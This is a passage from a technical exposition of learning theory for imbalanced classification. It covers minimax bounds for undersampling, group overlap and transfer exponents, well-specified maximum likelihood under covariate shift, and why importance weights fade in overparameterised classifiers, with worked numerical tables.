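2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal bins.
3. Count the examples of each class in each bin.
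4. Label a new input with the class that has more examples in its bin. Ties go to the minority class.

Suppose we draw 900 majority examples from the density 0.5 + x and 100 minority examples from the density 1.5 − x. We use five bins because the cube root of 100 is about 4.6. The counts below are invented but typical.

| Bin | Majority, all 900 | Majority after undersampling | Minority | Prediction | Best label |
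|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 110 | 13 | 27 | Minority | Minority |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 141 | 15 | 25 | Minority | Minority |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 182 | 22 | 21 | Majority | Changes at 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 214 | 23 | 16 | Majority | Majority |
| 0.8 to 1 | 253 | 27 | 11 | Majority | Majority |

Without undersampling, the classifier would predict the majority class in every bin, so its error on a balanced test would be 50%. After undersampling, it makes avoidable mistakes only between 0.4 and 0.5. Its test error is 38.0%, so its excess risk is half a percentage point.

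Undersampling works here because it makes the two classes' counts comparable. If n₁ⱼ majority examples remain in bin j, then K · n₁ⱼ/n_min is a histogram estimate of P₁ in that bin, and the same formula applied to the minority count estimates P₋₁. The class with more examples in a bin is therefore the one with the higher estimated density there.

The classifier can only choose the wrong label at x if the errors in the two density estimates add up to at least the true difference between the densities. Its excess risk is therefore at most half the combined error of the two histograms, where a histogram's error is the area between it and the true density. This error has two parts:

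- **Bias.** A histogram is flat within each bin, but the true density may slope. Even with unlimited data, the resulting error is at most 1/(2K) per class. Narrower bins reduce it.
- **Variance.** Each bin has only about n_min/K examples from each class, so its counts are partly random. The expected error from this is at most √(K/n_min) per class. Wider bins reduce it.

Taking half the total for the two classes gives

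excess risk ≤ √(K/n_min) + 1/(2K).

With 8,000 minority examples, the bound varies with the number of bins as follows.

| Bins | Variance part | Bias part | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points | 10.0 points | 12.5 points |
| 10 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 20 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 40 | 7.1 points | 1.3 points | 8.3 points |
| 80 | 10.0 points | 0.6 points | 10.6 points |

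The best number of bins is 20, the cube root of 8,000. In general, setting K = n_min^(1/3) makes the upper bound 1.5/n_min^(1/3), which shrinks at the same rate as the lower bound. This K also made the lower bound as large as possible. Features of the densities wider than a bin can be learned from the minority examples, and narrower ones have little effect on the error.

Chatterji and colleagues derive the same rate slightly differently. They take the histogram's error from a 1981 theorem and state the result as C/n_min^(1/3), where C is a constant they don't calculate. The value of 1.5 comes from the simpler calculation above.

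### What "optimal" means

For every algorithm, the worst-case excess risk falls no faster than n_min^(−1/3). The undersampled binning estimator achieves that rate, so undersampling is minimax optimal.

The upper bound of 1.5/n_min^(1/3) is 900 times the lower bound of 1/(600 · n_min^(1/3)). With 8,000 minority examples, the two bounds are 7.5 points and 0.008 points. The minimax excess risk lies somewhere between them, so the proofs don't rule out a method that beats undersampling by a large constant factor. The upper bound is also weak when there are few minority examples. Tossing a coin has at most 12.5 points of excess risk on these problems, and the bound is lower than that only with more than 1,728 minority examples.

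The best method that receives all the data is at least as good as the best method that undersamples, because a method with all the data can always undersample it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that discarding data is better than keeping it. In the example above, a method could keep all 1,000 examples and label a bin as minority whenever more than 10% of its examples are from the minority class, since 10% is the minority's share of the training set. This gives the same labels as undersampling in the four outer bins. It labels the middle bin as minority, which is no better or worse because the best label changes halfway across the bin. This method also achieves the n_min^(−1/3) rate, so it is minimax optimal too.

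The histogram calculation suggests how much keeping the data could help. If each class has its own bin width, suited to its own number of examples, the bound on excess risk is proportional to

n_maj^(−1/3) + n_min^(−1/3).

This formula follows from the bias and variance calculation above, but it is not in Chatterji and colleagues' paper. Undersampling replaces n_maj with n_min, which gives 2 · n_min^(−1/3).

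| Majority examples used | Minority examples | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (after undersampling) | 1,000 | 0.200 |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.150 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.110 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.100 |

Unlimited majority data can at most halve the sum. With 8,000 majority and 1,000 minority examples, adding 7,000 minority examples would reduce the sum as much as adding infinitely many majority examples. The earlier calculation for a single fixed classifier also gave a factor of two. The table compares guarantees, so the actual errors may differ by more or less. A factor of two is also worth having if the majority examples are already available and take little compute to process.

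A minimax result also describes the hardest problems, which may be unlike the problem at hand. In the proof's hard problems, the classes are almost identical. With 10 bins, the best possible classifier is wrong 49.7% of the time on average. The proof also uses different problems for different dataset sizes, with finer bumps when there are more minority examples. On a fixed problem, the error may fall faster. In the example with sloping densities, the avoidable error in the middle bin is 1/(8K²) when the number of bins, K, is odd. If K grows with the cube root of n_min, this error falls in proportion to n_min^(−2/3), so eight times as many minority examples would reduce it to a quarter instead of a half.

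Some of the literature on imbalanced data uses "minimax" differently. In *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, Choi and Seo (2025) use it for a classifier that minimises the error on its worst class. They take the maximum over the class proportions in the test data for one fixed problem, and it occurs when every test example belongs to the class with the highest error. Chatterji and colleagues fix the proportions at half and half and take the maximum over problems, so a classifier can be minimax in one sense and not in the other.

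### Inputs with many dimensions

The nonparametric rate is much slower when each input consists of many numbers, as real inputs usually do. With d numbers per input, K divisions along each axis produce K^d cells, so each cell contains far fewer examples. The variance part of the error grows to about √(K^d/n_min), while the bias stays proportional to 1/K. Balancing the two gives a rate of n_min^(−1/(d+2)).

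*Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem* (Maity, Sun and Banerjee, 2020) proves that this exponent is the best possible when neither class is rare. Chatterji and colleagues work in one dimension and say that their result extends easily to higher dimensions. The bump argument does extend to d dimensions, because each minority example then gives evidence proportional to 1/K^(d+2) instead of 1/K³.

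Halving the rate requires 2^(d+2) times as many minority examples.

| Dimensions | Rate with 1,000 minority examples | Increase in minority examples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.18 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.56 | 4,096 times |
| 100 | 0.93 | About 5 × 10³⁰ times |

A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. At the theorem's rate, no realistic dataset would be large enough to learn anything from such images, yet neural networks learn to classify them from a few thousand examples. So photographs must have much more structure than the Lipschitz condition assumes, and networks must be able to use it. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how quickly a network will improve with more minority examples. Minority examples may still matter most, but that has to be tested, as Chatterji and colleagues do with a small experiment on images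 of cats and dogs.

### Looser bounds from related problems

Earlier lower bounds also apply to label shift, but they don't show how accuracy depends on the number of minority examples. Maity and colleagues treat label shift as a transfer-learning problem, in which a learner uses data from one distribution to make predictions on another. In one dimension, and with no further assumptions about how clearly the classes differ, the relevant part of their bound is n^(−1/3), where n is the total number of training examples. Because this term depends only on the total, it doesn't rule out majority examples being as useful as minority ones.

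The two results are consistent because Maity and colleagues assume that each class makes up at least some fixed fraction of the data. The total and the minority count then grow together, so the two rates differ by at most a constant factor. They make this assumption "to avoid the issues that arise from class imbalance", noting that the ratio of the densities is hard to estimate when either class has few examples. Their classifier also chooses how much to smooth based on the size of the smaller class.

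Their result also shows how much easier problems can be when few inputs are close to a toss-up between the classes. A parameter β measures how rare such inputs are, and in one dimension the rate becomes n^(−(1+β)/3). In the sloping example, the probability that an input is within a given distance of a toss-up is proportional to that distance, so β = 1 and the rate is n^(−2/3), the same exponent as for the avoidable error in the middle bin.

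The other is to show how not knowing the test proportions affects the rate. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the learner knows the test set is balanced. Maity and colleagues find that if the learner has to estimate the proportions from n_test unlabelled test inputs, the rate for β = 0 in one dimension is the larger of n^(−1/3) and n_test^(−1/2). With a million training examples that include plenty from both classes, the two terms are equal at 10,000 unlabelled test inputs, and adding more doesn't improve the rate. They also prove that the method of Lipton and colleagues, which estimates the proportions from a classifier's predictions, achieves the best possible rate.

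A lower bound from cost-sensitive classification, where mistakes on one class carry a larger penalty than mistakes on the other, is even less informative. Setting the penalties in proportion to the importance weights reproduces a balanced test. Chatterji and colleagues apply a 2018 minimax bound to this case and find that it falls as (1 + ρ)n rises, where ρ is the imbalance ratio. With n fixed, greater imbalance therefore lowers the bound, as if the problem had become easier.

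The table omits the constants from the three bounds, so only changes within a column are meaningful. The last column uses the larger of the two possible cost-sensitive rates.

| Majority examples | Minority examples | Minority-count bound, n_min^(−1/3) | Transfer-learning bound, n^(−1/3) | Cost-sensitive bound, 1/√((1 + ρ)n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.00003 |
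| 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.0050 |

Adding 990,000 majority examples lowers the transfer-learning bound by more than three quarters and the cost-sensitive bound by about 99%. Adding 7,000 minority examples instead raises the cost-sensitive bound. This does not make the looser bounds false, since a lower bound only rules out errors below it. The cost-sensitive bound also applies to classifiers from a family of limited complexity, which differs from the nonparametric setting.

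### Guarantees for methods that keep all the data

The minority count also determines the guarantee in later work on importance weighting. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, let the minority's share of the population, p, become arbitrarily small. Earlier analyses mostly treated p as fixed or bounded away from zero, and typically gave error bounds proportional to 1/(p√n) for n training examples. Their bound improves this to about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of minority examples.

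With a million examples of which 0.1% are from the minority class, the older formula gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing. The new one gives 0.032, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. It is tighter because it takes account of the variance of the weighted loss. Each minority example has a large weight, but 99.9% of the examples contribute nothing to the minority part of the loss, so the variance is much smaller than the large weights alone would suggest. Under a further assumption, called a Bernstein condition, the rate improves to 1/(np), or 0.001 in this example.

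These rates are faster than n_min^(−1/3) because they apply to families of limited complexity, such as linear classifiers. Aghbalou and colleagues also study nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are nonparametric and label an input according to the k closest training examples. With the classes weighted equally, the error approaches the best possible as the dataset grows, provided that k · p, the average number of minority examples among the k neighbours, also grows without limit. If the minority class makes up 0.1% of the data, a classifier needs 10,000 neighbours to include about 10 minority examples.

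Both results are upper bounds, so they don't rule out a method that gains more from majority examples. But the guarantee for importance weighting, which keeps all million examples, depends mainly on the thousand from the minority class.

Other theory suggests that performance may depend on more than the number of minority examples. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (Singh and Khim, 2022) derives guarantees for nearest-neighbour classifiers under measures such as precision and recall. Singh and Khim find that performance depends on the type of class imbalance as well as its severity. To obtain these guarantees, they bound the error in the estimated class probability at the worst input, which is stricter than requiring a low average error. They also cite earlier work in which undersampling reduced computation with little loss in statistical performance.

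Synthetic oversampling instead adds artificial minority examples to the training set, for instance by blending real ones. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (2025) analyses the method's excess risk. If the method generates the artificial examples from the training set alone, the lower bound of Chatterji and colleagues applies to it too, because these examples add no information about the minority density.

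## When majority examples help: overlap between groups and known structure

Under label shift, majority examples give no information about the minority density. They can be more useful under group-covariate shift, because the same rule relates inputs to labels in both groups. Suppose the chance of a disease depends only on a blood-test result x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Younger patients are the majority and mostly have low results, while older patients mostly have high ones. A young patient with a high result then helps us estimate how common the disease is at that result among patients of any age. Majority examples can therefore help wherever the two groups' inputs overlap.

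Chatterji and colleagues define the overlap between the two groups, τ, as one minus the total variation distance between their input distributions. If we draw the two density curves on the same axes, τ is the area under both. It is 0 when the groups have no inputs in common and 1 when their distributions are identical. The Lipschitz condition now applies to the label probabilities instead of the group densities, so the densities can have any shape.

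### A lower bound that depends on overlap

For problems with an overlap of at least τ, Chatterji and colleagues prove that

minimax excess risk ≥ 1 / (200 · (n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj · τ)^(1/3)).

The expression inside the cube root works as an effective sample count. In the proof's hard problems, the majority group has density 2 − τ in the left half of the interval and τ in the right half, and the minority group has the reverse. The right half therefore has the same density of examples as if n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj · τ examples were spread evenly over the whole interval. With no overlap (τ = 0), all the minority examples fall in the right half, so 1,000 of them are as dense there as 2,000 spread over the whole interval.

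The table uses 1,000 minority and 100,000 majority examples.

| Overlap τ | From the minority, n_min(2 − τ) | From the majority, n_maj · τ | Effective count | Lower bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0.040 points |
| 0.01 | 1,990 | 1,000 | 2,990 | 0.035 points |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 50,000 | 51,500 | 0.013 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 0.011 points |

An extra minority example adds 2 − τ to the count and an extra majority example adds τ, where τ is the overlap between the groups. At 1% overlap, one minority example adds as much as 199 majority examples, but at 50% overlap it adds only as much as three.

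The majority examples start to matter when τ is near 1/ρ, where ρ is the imbalance ratio, because n_maj · τ then equals n_min. Here, that threshold is an overlap of 0.01. Well below it, the effective count is about 2 · n_min and the minority examples alone determine the rate. Well above it, most of the count comes from the majority. With a million majority examples, the threshold would fall to 0.001, so an overlap that is negligible in one dataset can be important in a more imbalanced one.

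### What undersampling gives up

Chatterji and colleagues also prove that the undersampled binning estimator has an excess risk of at most C/n_min^(1/3) at every level of overlap, where C is a constant. Undersampling is therefore minimax optimal when τ is well below 1/ρ. At higher overlap, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of c(ρτ + 2)^(1/3), for another constant c. With ρ = 100, and ignoring c, this factor rises from 1.3 with no overlap to 4.7 with full overlap. At full overlap, the groups are identical and undersampling discards 99,000 useful examples for no benefit. Between the extremes, the paper does not establish whether undersampling is optimal.

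The answer depends on where the overlap lies, as two calculations with the same tools show. Neither is in the paper.

Suppose first that the majority covers the whole minority region evenly, as in the proof's hard problems. A binning classifier can then pool all the data and predict the more common label in each bin. Pooling works here, unlike under label shift, because both groups have nearly the same label probabilities within a bin. With K bins and an effective count of N, every bin has at least about N/K examples, and the excess risk is at most roughly √(K/N) + 2/K. Setting K near N^(1/3) makes this bound match the lower bound up to a constant. Undersampling has an effective count of 2,000 on these problems, whatever the overlap. At τ = 0.5, keeping all the data raises the count to 51,500 and improves the guarantee by a factor of about three.

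Now suppose all the majority examples fall in the left half of the interval, along with half of the minority examples. The overlap is again 0.5, and the right half contains 500 minority examples and no majority examples. Adding small, hard-to-detect bumps to the label probabilities there gives a lower bound of 0.056 points, which stays the same however many majority examples we add. For any fixed overlap below 1, the same argument gives a bound proportional to (1 − τ)^(2/3)/n_min^(1/3). The definition of overlap allows such problems, so undersampling still has the best possible rate over the full class. A method that pools the data can do much better on the first kind of problem but not on the second.

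Even where pooling does better, the gain may be modest. In ten dimensions, where the exponent is 1/12 instead of 1/3, increasing the effective count from 2,000 to 101,000 reduces the guaranteed error by only 28%.

### Overlap in real datasets

Chatterji and colleagues say that high overlap is unlikely in real datasets, but they don't measure it in any. They do cite benchmarks on which undersampling performs about as well as methods that keep all the data. Low overlap would explain this, but so would high overlap combined with a slow rate of improvement, so the benchmarks don't show that overlap is low.

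Training a classifier to tell two groups apart gives a rough test of their overlap. On a balanced mix of the groups, even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability τ/2, so the overlap is at most twice the error rate of any classifier. In the chest X-ray experiments of Compton and colleagues, a network could separate two pairs of hospital collections with 99.6% accuracy from a small patch of pixels. If it was equally accurate for both pairs, their overlap is at most 0.008, which is below 1/ρ for any imbalance ratio under 125. Waterbirds should also have low overlap, since lake backgrounds rarely look like forest backgrounds.

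The claim is therefore plausible for raw pixels, but low overlap in pixels is weak evidence that majority images are useless. If someone stamped a small mark in the corner of every minority image, the overlap would fall to zero because no majority image has the mark. The majority images would still be as informative about the labels as before, because a classifier could ignore the corner.

For a classifier that works on learned features, the overlap in those features is more relevant than the overlap in pixels. It can't be lower, because discarding information never makes two groups easier to tell apart. In Waterbirds, features that kept the bird and dropped the background could make images with matching and conflicting backgrounds look almost the same. Networks don't necessarily learn such features, and in the hospital experiments the learned features still revealed where an image came from.

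Even when the two groups' features overlap heavily, majority examples help only if the groups also share a rule from features to labels. In the earlier example of two X-ray scanners, the hospitals overlap by 0.5 in brightness, but pooling the data by brightness would mislead the classifier.

Experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that majority images can help despite low pixel overlap. Extra photographs reduced the number of drawings the models needed, presumably by teaching them about shapes that both kinds of image share. One drawing still helped as much as many photographs, as the theory would predict when overlap is low but useful.

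### How thinly the majority covers the minority

Overlap is a single total for the whole input space, so it can't distinguish even coverage from coverage with a hole in it. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, use a local measure instead. They consider a source distribution P with many labelled examples and a target distribution Q with few, which can stand for the majority and minority groups. Their transfer exponent, γ, is the smallest number for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

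P(ball of radius r around x) ≥ C · Q(the same ball) · r^γ

for essentially every target input x and every radius r, with distances scaled so that r is at most 1. If γ = 0, the majority keeps at least a fixed fraction of the minority's density however closely we zoom in. Larger values allow the majority to thin out faster at small scales. If some part of the minority region has no majority examples nearby, γ is infinite.

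For a minority that covers a one-dimensional region fairly evenly, and with the Lipschitz condition on label probabilities, the best possible excess risk on the minority is proportional to

(n_maj^(3/(3 + γ)) + n_min)^(−1/3).

Kpotufe and Martinet prove both an upper and a lower bound of this form. A nearest-neighbour classifier achieves it by pooling the two samples, with no undersampling. With 100,000 majority and 1,000 minority examples, and ignoring constants, the formula gives these effective counts:

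| Transfer exponent γ | From the majority | From both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| 1 | 5,600 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 320 | 1,320 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1,001 |

The case γ = 1 can occur with no overlap. Suppose majority inputs fill a square and minority inputs lie on a line through it. Almost no majority input lies exactly on the line, so τ = 0, but many lie close to it, and the Lipschitz condition makes them informative. The 100,000 majority examples then help about as much as 5,600 minority examples would. If the groups are swapped, γ becomes infinite, because most of the square is far from the line. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't capture this difference.

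Kpotufe and Martinet suggest that the favourable case is common in practice, since people often move from a large, generic dataset to a more structured part of it. They show that their lower bound holds even when the learner knows both input distributions exactly. Unlabelled inputs therefore can't improve the rate, although they help under label shift when the test proportions are unknown. Although γ isn't known in advance, a modified nearest-neighbour method achieves nearly the same rate without it, and needs minority labels only where majority examples are too sparse.

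### Transfer within a restricted family of classifiers

A majority example has only local influence in the nonparametric setting because the Lipschitz condition is weak. Suppose the disease has a 90% chance at a blood-test result of 0.5. The chance can't fall below 50% until the result reaches 0.9, so "disease" remains the right prediction up to that point. But if the chance at 0.5 is 51%, the right prediction could change at 0.51. In the hard problems, every probability is close to 50%, so distant examples are useless.

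Restricting the family of classifiers can give distant examples much more influence. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, study families of limited complexity and assume that the same classifier is best for both groups. Their transfer exponent, which we can call κ, is the smallest number for which a constant C satisfies

C · (excess error on the majority) ≥ (excess error on the minority)^κ

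for every classifier in the family, where excess error means error above the lowest in the family. With C = 1 and κ = 1, a classifier with 1% excess error on the majority has at most 1% on the minority. With κ = 2, it could have 10%.

In one of the paper's examples, the majority inputs lie on one sphere and the minority inputs on a larger or smaller sphere with the same centre. The family consists of flat boundaries through that centre. The groups do not overlap, but κ = 1, because moving an input directly towards or away from the centre never takes it across the boundary. For example, halving every pixel value in an image does not change such a classifier's answer. A majority example is therefore as useful as a minority example for learning to classify the minority.

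Majority examples can even be worth more than minority ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer, and it occurs when the majority inputs concentrate near the boundary between the classes or have less noisy labels. A classifier might learn the boundary from fewer examples if they are clean laboratory data rather than noisy field data. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), from the same line of research, expresses the majority's contribution as an effective sample size of n_maj^(1/κ), which is the best possible result in the worst case. With 100,000 majority examples, the effective sample size is 100,000 when κ = 1 and about 316 when κ = 2.

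Surprisingly, it follows that training only on the more informative group achieves the best worst-case rate for the minority. But it is hard to know which group that is. Training a classifier on each group and comparing the two on held-out minority data adds an error of about 1/√n_min, or 3 percentage points with 1,000 examples, which could outweigh the benefit of a large majority sample. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead take the classifiers that do nearly as well as possible on the majority and choose the one with the lowest minority error. This achieves the best rate even when κ is unknown.

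Combining the groups can still help. *Help Me Help You* (2024) identifies pairs of distributions whose samples contain complementary information, so using both gives a much faster rate than using either alone.

### When the form of the rule is known

The case for keeping majority data is strongest when the exact form of the rule is known. If a quantity follows a straight line, measurements at one end help to predict it at the other, because the same slope and intercept apply along the whole line. An error in the slope causes larger prediction errors farther from the measurements, but enough data can make the slope error as small as necessary.

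Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. A model is well specified if some choice of its parameters gives the true rule. When the model is well specified and the source sample is large enough, ordinary maximum likelihood on source data alone has an excess loss on the target of about

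Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how sensitive the loss is to the parameters on source and target inputs, n is the number of source examples, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The inverse of I_S describes the uncertainty in the estimated parameters, and I_T describes how much errors in them matter on the target. Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method that learns from the source examples can do better by more than such factors.

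A regression example shows how little overlap this requires. Suppose the outcome is an unknown slope times the input x, plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Majority inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and minority inputs follow one centred at 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The overlap is less than one in a million. The trace is 10² + 1² = 101, so n majority examples give a squared prediction error on the minority of about 101/n. A minority example is 101 times as informative about the slope as a majority example, because its input is much further from zero.

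| Training data | Information about the slope, in majority examples | Squared error on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 majority | 100,000 | 0.00101 |
| 1,000 minority | 101,000 | 0.00100 |
| 1,000 of each, after undersampling | 102,000 | 0.00099 |
| All 101,000 | 201,000 | 0.00050 |

Together, the majority examples are about as informative as the minority examples, and undersampling discards almost all of that information. A nonparametric method would learn practically nothing about the minority from the same majority data.

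Importance weighting would also do badly here, because imitating the minority distribution would mean giving nearly all the weight to the few majority examples with the highest inputs. Ge and colleagues show that weighting never has a better guarantee than ordinary maximum likelihood when the model is well specified. Their guarantee for weighting also requires an upper limit on the ratio of target density to source density, which these two bell curves don't have.

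Ge and colleagues apply the result to logistic regression, a standard linear classifier that outputs probabilities. In their example, the d-dimensional inputs shift by a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the label. The excess loss is proportional to (d + r²)/n, so with ten dimensions and a shift of 10, it is 11 times what it would be without the shift. The model has to learn from data that the direction is irrelevant, and any small weight it wrongly gives that direction affects its predictions more as the shift grows.

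The guarantee for this example is also much weaker than it looks from the formula, because it applies only when n exceeds a multiple of d⁴(1 + r⁶), which is more than ten billion examples with the same numbers. Ge and colleagues say this threshold may not be tight, since it comes from a framework that covers many kinds of model.

If the assumed form is wrong, more majority data can't correct it. Suppose the true average outcome is x², majority inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, minority inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the model is a straight line. With unlimited majority data, the fitted line predicts 1.83 at x = 2 instead of 4. Ge and colleagues prove that when the form is wrong, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer, while importance weighting converges to the best fit for the target. But weighting needs some majority examples in the minority region. This example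 has none, so only minority examples would show how the outcome behaves there.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, but a model that flexible can also represent many rules that agree with the true one on the majority inputs and differ on the minority. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the source data determine every parameter and that the training loss has a single minimum. A neural network with more parameters than training examples usually meets neither condition. Ordinary fitting can also fall short with less flexible methods. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) studies kernel methods, which fit smooth functions without a fixed number of parameters. As Ge and colleagues describe its results, unweighted fitting is provably suboptimal there, and a form of importance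 weighting with capped weights is optimal under a milder condition on the density ratio.

A restricted family also helps less under label shift, because the two classes may have nothing in common. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) compares guarantees for undersampling with guarantees for oversampling, which repeats minority examples or creates artificial ones. The main term is larger for undersampling because it discards majority data, but the guarantee for repeating examples has another term that depends only on the minority sample. Suppose both terms shrink as one over the square root of the number of examples. With 100,000 majority and 1,000 minority examples, and ignoring constants, the undersampling bound is 0.022. Repeating minority examples until the classes are equal lowers the main term to 0.002 but adds a minority term of 0.032.

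## Theory of linear and overparameterised classifiers

Importance weighting can only help if changing the importance weights changes the classifier. That may not happen with an overparameterised model, which has enough parameters to fit every training example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, using 5,000 images of each class and giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the importance weights clearly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training set, most of them had no detectable effect.

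The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is slightly inflated because each of those models was a majority vote of nine networks, but changing the weights made little difference to the labels.

Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. But the effect took more than 100 passes through the training data to fade, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so importance weights may still matter when training stops early. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

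When Byrd and Lipton discarded images of one class, the networks predicted that class less often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this.

### Why the weights fade

A linear classifier gives each input a score and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The margin, z, of a training example is the size of its score, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. The usual training loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) when z is large.

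If a classifier separates the two classes in the training data, doubling all its parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss without moving the boundary, so training keeps making the parameters larger. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the boundary meanwhile approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes.

Importance weights don't change this outcome. An example with a weight of 3 adds as much to the loss as three copies of it, and extra copies don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest points (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*). Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove the result formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

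A small invented example shows how the effect fades. Suppose there is one majority example at −1 and one minority example at +1, and the classifier's score is a(x − t), where t is the boundary and a is the steepness. With a weight of w on the minority example and a loss of e^(−z), the total loss is

e^(−a(1 + t)) + w · e^(−a(1 − t)).

For a given steepness a, the best boundary is at t = −ln(w)/(2a). With a weight of 9, the boundary shifts from the midpoint towards the majority example by 0.55 when a = 2, but by only 0.01 when a = 100. L2 regularisation preserves some of the effect of the weights because it stops the steepness from growing indefinitely. But the size of the effect then also depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton see no principled way to choose that strength.

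### A loss that preserves the weights

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the loss rather than to the number of parameters. They replace the tail with one that falls as 1/z^α, for a constant α > 0. With α = 1, the best boundary in the example satisfies (1 − t)/(1 + t) = √w, regardless of the steepness.

| Steepness, a | Boundary with loss e^(−z) and w = 9 | Boundary with loss 1/z and w = 9 |
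|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.50 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.50 |

Wang and colleagues prove that, for any separable data, training a linear classifier with this loss leads to a boundary that depends on the weights. They then study label shift in a problem with two clusters of inputs, one for each class, whose centres lie in perpendicular directions. Learning about one cluster therefore gives no information about the centre of the other. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 12.5% on balanced test data. With the new loss and suitable weights, the error is at most

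exp(−c · (n/ρ) · ‖μ‖⁴/d),

where n is the number of training examples, ρ is the imbalance ratio, ‖μ‖ is the distance of each cluster's centre from zero, d is the number of features and c is a constant. Since n/ρ is always between one and two times the number of minority examples, surplus majority examples hardly improve this guarantee.

Suitable weights for minority examples in this theorem are close to ρ³, rather than the usual ρ, where ρ is the ratio of majority to minority examples. If the majority has ten times as many examples, each minority example needs a weight of about 1,000. Each one needs ten times the influence on the boundary to make up for the smaller number, but with so many features, multiplying an example's weight by w multiplies its influence by only about the cube root of w. The theorem requires the number of features to grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of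 examples, so this rule may not apply to more ordinary problems.

In experiments, importance weights did help networks that were trained with the new loss until they fitted every training example. Wang and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 training set with ten cats for every dog and a small sample of CelebA whose four groups ranged from 33 to 1,446 images. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and the same weighting method, and raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped further. They still describe undersampling with the usual loss as a strong baseline.

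### Memorising the minority

Fitting every training example can make a classifier rely on a spurious correlation in the data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used importance weighting to train models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds. Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error.

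| Dataset | Lowest worst-group error among small models | Worst-group error of models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | At least 42.4% |

To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with three kinds of feature. The core feature reflects the label but is noisy. The spurious feature reflects an attribute, such as the background, with very little noise. This attribute matches the label in the majority groups but not in the minority groups. The remaining N features are pure noise.

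When N is large, the noise features almost uniquely identify each training example. The classifier can use them to correct its answer on one example with almost no effect on its other predictions. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorisation. It gives the right answer in training but doesn't help with new examples from the same group.

Each memorised example makes the parameters larger. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest parameters that give every training example a margin of at least 1, so it tends to memorise as few examples as possible. If it relies on the spurious feature, it only has to memorise the minority examples. If it relies on the core feature, it has to memorise every example whose core feature is too noisy, including those in the majority. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the squared size of the parameters grows at most in proportion to the number of minority examples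 when the classifier relies on the spurious feature, and at least in proportion to the total number of examples when it relies on the core feature.

A simple count shows the effect of surplus majority examples. Suppose the core feature points to the wrong label in 16% of examples, the spurious feature has no noise, and there are 300 minority examples.

| Majority examples | Memorised when using the spurious feature | Memorised when using the core feature |
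|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 208 |
| 2,700 | 300 | 480 |
| 27,000 | 300 | 4,368 |

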